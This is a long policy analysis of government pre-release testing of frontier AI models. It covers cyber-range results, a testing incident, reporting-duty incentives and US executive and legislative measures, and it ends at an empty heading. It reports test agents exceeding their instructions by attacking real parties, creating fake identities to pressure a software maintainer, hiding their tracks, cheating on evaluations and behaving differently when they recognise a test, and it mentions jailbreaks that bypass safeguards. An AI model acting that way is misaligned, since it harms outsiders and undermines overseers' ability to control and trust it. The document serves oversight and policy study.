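In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The testers could still bypass every system they tested. Transformer reports that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities but credit CAISI with none. This is only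 weak evidence about CAISI's skill, because CAISI may have reported findings that the companies did not publish.

AISI measures hacking ability on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones, the weakly defended 32-step network AISI also used to compare open-weight models. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version finished 6 of 10 in May. Ten attempts give only a rough measure, because two versions with the same true success rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts on an industrial control network that no earlier model had solved, which is better evidence of progress.

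In September, AISI published tests of what GPT-6 Astra would do without permission, which a score for hacking skill alone would not have revealed. The model was working on a simulated security exercise with its cyber classifiers switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, putting malicious code into software that other people install, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

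AISI's newest result comes from its hardest range, Zero Energy, a simulated research company with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The NCSC advised organisations to treat cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

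### Why a test result can mislead

A cyber range can make a model look more dangerous than it is. No human defenders were watching Zero Energy, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A network configuration error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to protect, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also suggested that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

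The same test can understate the danger. A larger budget, better software tools or a human helper might have improved the models' results. A government should therefore treat a success as evidence that the model can do the task under the stated conditions, and a failure as much weaker evidence that it can't.

Models that recognise a test create a harder problem. A model might behave well because it detects an evaluation, or attack more freely because it concludes that nothing in the simulation is real. AISI called this the main limitation of its September results. In another experiment, AISI placed an open-source agent in an isolated environment, where it could identify the institute by name, infer who was operating the agent and reconstruct part of the institute's research history. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model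 is reliable.

New models also become too capable for the tests. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Once a model solves a range every time, the success rate cannot show how much better its successor is, though differences in time and cost still help. GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429 to solve Zero Energy, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

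A 30-day review is long enough to run such tests, especially if many copies of the model work at once, but far too short to build another range like Zero Energy. Testers must have their tasks ready before the model arrives, so earlier notice of a large jump in ability would help them even without earlier access. The version they receive may also change before release. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the public version had stronger safeguards.

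Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out that hacking is one of the easier subjects to test, because a model either exploits a real software flaw or it doesn't. An agency that is good at testing for hacking may still be poor at judging biological risk.

### AISI's accident on the live internet

Government testing can itself put outsiders at risk. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times, using seven models and two cyber ranges. It let the agents use the live internet to download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions, in 10 of those runs, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%).

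In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the change. One agent also left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

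The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being vigilant.

AISI had given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from its isolated machines. The programmer Simon Willison criticised the institute for running them without any limits on what they could reach online, and called the attacks "entirely unsurprising". The instructions were faulty too. OpenAI says the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. But AISI acknowledges that nobody specifically told the agents not to target people on the internet, and that in some runs an error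 led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. Some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

AISI had reason to be more careful. A week before the alert, it had reported finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, and OpenAI had disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. AISI conceded that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It is now adding tighter network controls and live monitoring, and it ran Zero Energy with the internet off. Turning the internet off reduces the danger to outsiders but makes the test less realistic, since a real attacker can go online for tools. More government testing would mean running powerful models without their usual safeguards more often, so containment has to improve along with the tests.

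### Whether private testers could do the job

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who wants mandatory government reviews, argued in November that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk. He is right about clearances, because a tester who cannot read intelligence about which systems a hostile state is targeting may choose the wrong things to test. But a government can clear outside experts, so this objection to using them can be overcome.

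His claim about capacity is weaker. Irregular, the private company whose test environment once let an OpenAI model onto the internet, tested how well GPT-6 Astra finds unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 39% of hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, so Irregular's tests could still measure further progress, which AISI's hardest range no longer can. METR's work inside Anthropic and OpenAI also shows that some private testers are very skilled.

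AISI itself depends on outside experts. The security company SpecterOps helped it build Zero Energy, and AISI planned to have METR review the July incident. Skilled evaluators work both inside and outside government, but the government has access to secrets and does not depend on developers' fees. The Federation of American Scientists suggests a middle course: federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory would assess models for the government. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and developers do not pay them.

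### How access builds competence

People learn to test frontier models largely by testing them. This weakens one argument opponents can make, that a government should not see models until it has people who understand them. AISI's July accident exposed a kind of attack its staff had not expected. Two months later, AISI published simulations that measured how often GPT-6 Astra attempted something similar, and concluded that information from past incidents was valuable for assessing new models. Its staff could not have learned this from published benchmark scores.

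Access may also help governments recruit, because it lets researchers study models and safeguards that few people outside the companies can examine. AISI built a technical team of more than 30 researchers within about six months of its founding in November 2023.

CAISI's history shows that governments need more than access to understand frontier models. CAISI and its predecessor have tested these models since 2024, but CAISI has had little money, and since April it has lost two directors and the ability to publish. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that Congress should increase CAISI's funding and protect its mission from political turnover. Without that stability, experts may leave with what they have learned, and CAISI will have to start again with models that are harder to test.

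## Does a duty to report results discourage testing?

Government testers see only a few models, usually for a few weeks, so most of what anyone knows about an unreleased model comes from its developer's own tests. A duty to report the results could discourage those tests. If a worrying result obliges a company to notify an agency, answer its questions and perhaps postpone a release, the company may prefer not to run the test.

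### When it pays not to look

Suppose a company gains B from knowing what its model can do, for instance because it can fix a fault before customers find it. Testing has probability p of producing a result that triggers a legal duty, the consequences of which cost the company C. The company tests voluntarily only if B is greater than p × C.

Suppose B is 10 and C is 50, in any unit of money, and p is 0.3. The expected cost is 0.3 × 50, or 15, which is more than B, so the company does not test. A safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from penalty for what it reports in good faith, might cut C to 20. The expected cost then falls to 6, which is less than B, so the company tests.

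A government could instead require the test. If the agency catches one in five companies that skip it and fines them 50, skipping costs a company 10 on average. Testing leaves it only 5 worse off, so it tests. With these numbers, the company would do better to skip the test if the chance of detection fell below one in ten.

A duty to report results is most likely to discourage tests with little commercial value. Whatever the law requires, a company will measure how well its model writes code, because customers pay for that ability. It has less to gain from finding out whether the model would tamper with the systems that monitor it.

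Environmental regulators faced the same problem in the 1990s. The Coors Brewing Company reviewed its operations in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines based on the company's own disclosure, although it would never have known about the emissions otherwise, according to *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000).

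In their mathematical model, an investigation also makes the regulator more likely to learn of a fault. Suppose a fault does damage of 100, and the regulator discovers it half the time if the company has investigated but only a fifth of the time if not. With a fine of 200, a company that investigates and leaves the fault unfixed expects to pay 100, which equals the damage. A company that never investigated expects to pay only 40. Finding and fixing the fault therefore saves the company 40 in fines, though it saves society 100. If the fault is too expensive to fix, looking for it only raises the company's expected fine from 40 to 100.

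Pfaff and Sanchirico's benchmark solution is a higher fine for companies that did not investigate. In this example the fine would be 500, so that these companies also expect to pay 100 and gain nothing from ignorance. The regulator would have to know which companies had investigated, which is difficult. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest relying on indirect signs, such as whether the company disclosed the fault or tried to correct it.

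### Weaker tests and other ways around a duty

A company can also choose an easier test. Suppose the easier test brings a benefit of 8 instead of 10 and has only a 0.1 chance of a bad result. The table shows what the company expects to gain or lose, assuming that either test would satisfy a legal requirement.

| Rule | Thorough test | Easier test | No test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad result costs 50 | −5 | 3 | 0 |
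| Safe harbour cuts the cost to 20 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Testing required, no safe harbour | −5 | 3 | −10 |

The company always picks the easier test. A safe harbour would make the thorough test the better choice only if it brought the cost below 10. A law that requires testing therefore needs to specify how hard testers must try and which version of the model they must test.

A developer can get a reassuring result by testing a model only with its safeguards on. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, warns that such results make a model look less dangerous than it might be if someone bypasses the safeguards.

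Staff might also pass on bad results only by word of mouth, so that an agency requesting the files would find nothing, but a court can still order employees to testify. A company could also have a contractor run the test and keep the written results. Whether this protects the company depends on whether the law treats it as knowing those results, which SB 53 leaves unclear. Lawmakers could remove this uncertainty by treating a contractor's findings as the company's own.

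The state laws do not count access given mainly for evaluation as deployment, so a company might label a partner's everyday use as research. Or it might keep the model in-house to avoid the report due at release, though it would give up the sales. No AI company is publicly known to have used any of these methods to escape a reporting duty.

### Evidence from other fields

The fullest evidence on safe harbours comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which introduced its Audit Policy in 1995. The EPA divides a fine into the money a company saved by breaking the rule and a "gravity" component for the seriousness of the violation. Under the 2000 version of the policy, it waives the whole gravity component if the company finds the violation through systematic auditing, discloses it within 21 days, corrects it within 60 days and meets certain other conditions. If the company finds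 the violation some other way but meets the other conditions, the EPA waives 75% of the gravity component. Repeated violations and those that caused or may cause serious harm do not qualify.

Companies that disclosed violations under the EPA's Audit Policy mostly reported minor paperwork failures. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, covering about 3,400 violations, with the EPA's ordinary enforcement cases from the same years. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations, but only 17.0% of those in the ordinary cases. Before any reduction, the average fine per violation was $5,674 under the policy and $17,800 in ordinary administrative cases.

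The structure of the discount may explain why. A company gains by confessing only if the share of the fine that the EPA waives is greater than the company's chance of escaping detection. When the telephone company GTE disclosed that it had not notified the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid, the EPA waived $2.38 million, or 98% of its fine. At that discount, confessing pays if the chance of detection is above 2%. If a company had saved so much money by polluting that the waiver covered only 40% of its fine, the chance of detection would have to exceed 60%. Pfaff and Sanchirico lacked the data to test this explanation. Among other explanations, they suggest that paperwork failures may be cheaper to find and that admitting to illegal emissions may invite private lawsuits.

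Their study shows that a safe harbour can attract thousands of reports, few of them serious. It cannot show whether the policy led companies to audit more, because the EPA has no record of audits that companies did not disclose.

The same data include some chemical-risk reporting. Violations of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which requires companies to tell the authorities about hazardous chemicals, made up 72.2% of disclosed violations and 10.6% of those in ordinary administrative cases. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the average fine was $9,672 for disclosed violations and $40,522 for the rest. These figures show which violations companies disclosed, but they don't measure whether a duty to report toxicity results made chemical companies run fewer toxicity tests, which would be the closest parallel to AI.

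A later study of the Audit Policy, *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007), is more encouraging. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003. Toffel and Short found that regulators enforcing the Clean Air Act later reduced their scrutiny of facilities that had disclosed, especially those with good records, and that the disclosing facilities' compliance records improved. They mention that goodwill might also lead inspectors to cite fewer violations, so the improvement may partly reflect leniency. They also cite research showing that companies were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected or prosecuted them. A safe harbour thus seems to work best when companies fear that the regulator will find the problem anyway.

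Confidential aviation reporting offers little firm evidence on this question. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched its Aviation Safety Reporting Program in 1975. Toffel and Short note that nearly three decades later, the US General Accounting Office found that the FAA and NASA had no formal national evaluation of the programme's overall effectiveness. Someone deciding whether to report a problem that occurred in flight also faces a different choice from a company deciding whether to run a test.

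Checks by outsiders have produced mixed results. In the 1990s the US Department of Labor encouraged clothing companies to monitor their suppliers in Los Angeles. The companies and the monitors they hired carried out more than 10,000 audits in 1998, ten times the number of state and federal inspections. One study that Toffel and Short describe found that the audits were erratic and often breached the department's guidelines. Another found that monitored suppliers committed fewer and less serious minimum-wage violations, so the monitoring may have helped even though it was uneven.

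### Evidence from AI companies

There appears to be no direct evidence on whether AI companies test less when they have to report the results. Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to publish information about internal governance could discourage a company from examining its own practices too closely, though they give no data. Their warning is about publication, but they expect confidential reviews to make companies less averse to scrutiny.

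How companies treat outside testers gives some indirect evidence. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief based on a 2024 study of seven leading developers, found that none fully protected independent researchers who tested their systems. It attributes the companies' reluctance to do so to a fear of exposing flaws. But a company that keeps outsiders away may still test thoroughly in private, and fear of embarrassment is different from fear of a legal duty to report results.

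Invited testers can also hold back findings. After examining four companies' internal models, METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* calls for clearer standards on what future assessors and the public should see. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. A developer that can choose its tester may therefore get a gentler test without cancelling any testing.

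Now that SB 53 is in force, an auditor with access to companies' internal records could check whether the duty to report discourages testing. The auditor would learn most by comparing tests whose results can trigger the duty with tests whose results cannot. If companies cut back only on tests that can trigger it, that would be the first direct evidence for the objection.

### The limits of a safe harbour

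A safe harbour removes penalties, but C may also include a delayed release, bad publicity and lawsuits. In the first example, the company tests only if C is below about 33. If the delay alone costs 40, the company will not test even if it is exempt from fines.

Waiving the penalty for a danger that a company reports also gives the company less reason to prevent it. The EPA limits this effect by excluding violations that cause serious harm from its penalty relief. The same exclusion for AI would remove protection from the test results a government most needs to see. Raising the penalty for failing to test, as Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest, avoids this dilemma because the company remains responsible for the danger itself.

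Existing proposals for AI mostly protect conduct other than self-reporting. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes shielding outside researchers and auditors from lawsuits and account suspensions if they follow agreed rules, disclose flaws responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. Companies could promise much of this by contract before any law passes. These protections would encourage outside testing, but they would not cover what a developer reports about itself.

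The policy writer Dean Ball has proposed a safe harbour that would protect developers from some liability. It would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models or from a loss of control, according to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a post on LessWrong. Ball's example of a loss of control is a model that escapes from a test and defrauds people online. There are good reasons to keep a company liable to the victims in such a case, but these exclusions mean the proposal would do nothing to encourage reports about unreleased models. A narrower rule could bar the agency from using a company's report to fine it, while leaving victims free to sue.

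### Triggers that do not depend on the result

Lawmakers can also change what triggers the duty to report. If every large developer must file a report each quarter, whatever its tests find and even if it runs none, the filing cost, R, is the same either way. A company gets B − R if it tests and −R if it doesn't, so R no longer affects the choice. The trigger could also be the amount of computing used in training or the start of internal use, with the same effect.

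Even with a fixed reporting date, companies can still have reasons to avoid testing. If the report must include test results, the agency may react to bad ones, and a company that ran no tests may have nothing to include. California's quarterly summaries could have this problem because each company decides what to assess. It would be better to also ask companies questions they can answer without testing for danger, such as how long their models work without human direction.

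Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days or whenever a company's use of its internal models changes significantly, whichever comes first. The fixed schedule is easier to enforce. The second trigger could produce a report sooner, but it relies on the company to recognise the change, and frequent changes might tempt the company to rush its reports.

On 18 November, an expert panel convened by Governor Newsom recommended that California make independent testing mandatory and consider having state officials assign the evaluations to auditors. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the panel also wants developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. If the state chose the auditor, a company could no longer pick a lenient one. A company also could not avoid reporting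 its computing use by skipping safety tests, because that figure does not depend on them. Legislators cannot introduce bills based on these recommendations until 7 December.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A federal bill shows how much it matters what triggers a duty to report. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of becoming aware of them.

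The bill applies to a company that offers others a system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and earned at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) interprets this as covering only systems offered to third parties, which would leave out unreleased models. The wording leaves some room for argument because the third-party condition appears in the definition of a covered company, while the definition of a covered technology mentions only the cost of computing.

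Reportable incidents include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. These incidents are reportable even if they cause no harm, so in that respect the bill is broader than the state laws. But an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

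In the model's terms, this exclusion reduces to zero the chance that a test triggers a duty to report. The bill would give a developer no reason to avoid testing whether its AI model resists being shut down, but if the test showed that it does, the developer would not have to tell the government. The exclusion also gives companies a reason to call their work a test. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment but does not define "other structured testing", so a company might argue that any research run with a set task and a score qualifies.

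According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, an event identical to the Hugging Face breach would not appear to trigger the bill's emergency powers. Broadband Breakfast treats the question as open. A regulator could argue that agents on the open internet had left the controlled environment, and OpenAI could reply that the whole exercise was still structured testing.

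The drafters probably did not have this case in mind. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. But the sponsors then cited the breach as a reason for the bill, and the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu promoted the bill's incident reports as a way to "actually learn from failures".

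A narrower exemption could protect tests while still requiring companies to report escapes. The state laws exempt deception by a model only in a test designed to provoke it. Congress could similarly end the federal exemption as soon as a model affected a computer outside the test environment, regardless of what the company called the exercise. The Department of Homeland Security could not easily make this change, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of a covered company and a covered technology but not the definition of an incident.

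The bill also lacks a full safe harbour. A violation could cost up to $2 million a day, and the department would have to consider good faith and voluntary disclosure when setting the penalty, but would not have to reduce it. Companies would have 30 days to correct trivial violations, and their non-public reports would be exempt from public records laws.

On 26 November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. The act does not require testing, but he is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that could add that requirement.

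## Does visibility turn into government approval?

Some opponents might accept a duty to report if they believed it would not expand. They fear that a government able to see a model before release will soon decide whether the company may release it. This is a slippery-slope argument, which opposes a modest step because it is likely to lead to a worse one. Its strength depends on how likely each further step is.

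### The steps from seeing to approving

The argument starts with an official who learns that an unreleased model can do something dangerous. If the official stays silent and somebody uses the model in an attack, the public will want to know why. To use invented numbers, suppose the official puts the chance of an attack at 2% and rates the personal harm from the blame at 100, and the harm from asking the company to wait at 1. Silence then has an expected harm of 2, so the official asks for a delay. An official who had never seen the model could plead ignorance, which might reduce the harm from the blame to 20 and the expected harm to 0.4. In this example, only the official who has seen the model has enough reason to ask for a delay.

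The company then agrees to the government's request because it needs federal contracts, export licences and security clearances. After a few such requests, no company releases a model without first hearing from the government. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, predicts that a regulatory choke point will "inevitably become a tool of political power".

Visibility would turn into approval through three steps, each of which can be tested against evidence. Officials who see a danger would have to ask for a delay instead of just issuing a warning. Companies would have to comply even when they would rather not. Later releases would then have to wait routinely for the government's answer. Even if each step is plausible, all three together can still be unlikely. If each has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all three is 0.7³, or about 34%.

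### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

The best American test of whether visibility turns into approval is Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Section 3 covers frontier models and gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to carry it out.

**Classified benchmark and covered models.** Section 3(a) directs the agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might not learn how close its model came to the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*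 (2026) notes that the order itself does not define a covered model.

Tech Policy Press argued in August that any such threshold should be only an administrative screen for choosing which models to examine more closely. If officials came to assume that covered models were unsafe, companies would have to justify releasing them.

Section 3(b) requires agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered, then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The public may have to wait longer than that, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. If the government gets the full 30 days and partners then use the model for two weeks, the public gets it 44 days after the government did.

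The order leaves it to the framework to set confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk and intellectual-property requirements for the access. Developers would also work with the government to choose the trusted partners. That goes beyond visibility, because officials would both learn about a model and help decide who uses it.

Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in section 3 shall be construed to authorise a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This is weaker than a ban because it prevents officials from citing section 3 as their authority for such a requirement but does not stop them from relying on another law. Section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing powers. It also provides that the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a company that believed officials had violated section 3(c) could not sue to enforce it.

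The order contains no power to block a release, extend the 30 days or require changes to a model.

### From export controls to an unpublished framework

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power. It directed Anthropic to deny foreign nationals, both in the United States and abroad, access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the version open to the public. The directive took effect immediately, and according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore suspended both models for everyone.

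The letter did not explain the national security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. The company reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, previously known software flaws. It found that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the government had apparently learned of the jailbreak through Amazon. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to every company would in effect halt all new releases.

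Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the legal basis. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets its export-control bureau privately tell one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from listed countries, including Russia and China, but restricted foreigners of every nationality. It also relied on the idea of a deemed export, under which releasing technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country.

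It is doubtful that a chatbot's reply releases technology. A user sees the answer but not the model's weights or code, and the bureau said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release. Commerce could argue that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by distillation. But the export rules do not treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner as a deemed export, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the program's source code. One plaintiff, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June.

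OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still offline. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities. At the government's request, it would first release the models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given a broad launch "the green light", according to the Center for American Progress. The government's request had delayed the public launch by about 12 days.

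Commerce withdrew the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and users regained access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Other developers could not tell from either explanation how to avoid receiving the same letter.

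The voluntary framework might have done so. At the start of July, The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that officials and companies were discussing benchmarks, timelines and who could have access. Four weeks later, Hess's *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026) reported that it was still unclear what the review would involve and whether it would really be voluntary.

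A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had still not published it in October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing them with other governments. At the end of that month, the administration refused a public records request for the framework.

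### Licensing or cooperation

On the day of OpenAI's announcement, the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said the order created a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". It complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached a similar conclusion in August, arguing that no single step amounts to a licensing system, but that together the steps let the president decide what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public gets them. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz also calls the arrangement de facto licensing.

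The administration describes its policy as cooperation. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. On this account, the export controls addressed a specific risk of foreign misuse and ended once officials had evaluated it. OpenAI agreed to a request, and the testing framework remains voluntary.

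At a White House meeting in November, officials discussed testing before release and still treated it as voluntary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk. Trump's Super Intelligence Force also urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months to encourage reporting. This move away from the force's threats in October suggests that pressure for information does not always grow.

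The critics are right about the Anthropic case in a narrow sense, because for 18 days the company legally needed a licence to let foreigners use two named models. But those models were already in use, so the requirement was closer to a recall than to approval before release. The administration's account is also incomplete, because a measure aimed at foreigners removed the models for Americans too.

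Whether the GPT-5.6 request was truly voluntary is harder to judge. OpenAI could have refused, but the government had just taken a competitor's best model off the market. The Center for American Progress treats the Anthropic controls as an implicit threat to every developer. That is a reasonable inference, although OpenAI has not confirmed that this was why it agreed. The best test would be whether a company could refuse a request and release its model on schedule without consequences, but none is publicly known to have tried.

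Companies may also change their plans before anyone asks them to. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, describes the order as a voluntary framework with mandatory implications. Skadden, another law firm, advises developers in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. The government is also a potential customer. Three days after signing the order, Trump told national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

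The evidence that requests have become routine is weaker. An official described September's request to keep new models from British testers as standing policy, and the unpublished messages about trusted partners also suggest that officials are regularly involved in early access. This does not show that officials also decide the date of each public launch. Finding out would require the planned and actual launch dates of every model they reviewed, along with any requests they made.

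### Visibility that did not become a permit

President Biden's reporting order lasted almost 15 months without turning into a permit system. But the Commerce Department never finished the detailed rule, and models were much less capable then, so officials may never have seen anything that tempted them to intervene.

The federal testing agreements are a better comparison. For 22 months after signing them, OpenAI and Anthropic could still launch models without the government's consent. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) recounts that some companies had already promised to share information about their models. The James Madison Institute, despite its warning about choke points, cites this testing as an alternative that requires no new law. It also mentions a proposal by the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that companies share models with new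 abilities a few weeks before release. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 was much the same, and a request to limit the launch followed. So a voluntary arrangement without legal force can still lead to a delay.

Britain's AISI has tested unreleased models for about three years without gaining the power to block one. Even when GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest test, British officials responded only with defensive advice. This is good evidence that officials can see a danger and warn the public without stopping a release. It is weaker evidence of how companies would respond to pressure, because Britain has much less leverage over American developers than the US government does.

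### The American AI Security Act

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, called Executive Order 14409 a step in the right direction on the day Trump signed it. But he complained in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (Gottheimer, 2026) that its voluntary nature "lacks real teeth", and he wanted companies to be required to share dangerous models with the government. On 10 November, he and Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which would go further by making release depend on the outcome of a review. The comparison below uses MeriTalk's description of the bill.

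| | Executive Order 14409 | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Mandatory for covered models |
| Reviewer's access | The model | The model, plus information on training, safety tests and deployment plans |
| Dangers tested | Hacking | Hacking; chemical, biological and radiological weapons |
| Time allowed | Up to 30 days | 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension |
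| Release depends on | The company's decision | Generally, carrying out the NSA's recommendations |
| If the government is late | Not addressed | The company may release the model |

The bill would create a form of pre-approval, even though the NSA would issue recommendations and not licences. Some recommendations would hardly matter, but one to remove an ability that engineers cannot separate from the rest of the model would amount to a refusal. The deadline does limit the NSA's ability to block a model by doing nothing. Still, a full 60-day review would last longer than the seven weeks a leading model typically stays in first place, although part of the review could overlap with the company's own testing.

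Supporters of the slippery-slope argument can cite Gottheimer's shift from compulsory sharing in June to conditional release in the autumn. But he had wanted a mandate since the day of the order, so the order did not give him the idea. OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face between June and the autumn. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that he announced the bill days after Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. The bill is before two House committees and will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless it becomes law first.

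Giving a government more power over release would not necessarily let it see models earlier. The bill's reviews take place before a model's first release or after a substantial modification. As described, they would not cover a model that a company used for its own research and never released. A government could gain the power to block products while still learning little about the internal use that worries many supporters of visibility.

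### What caused the restrictions

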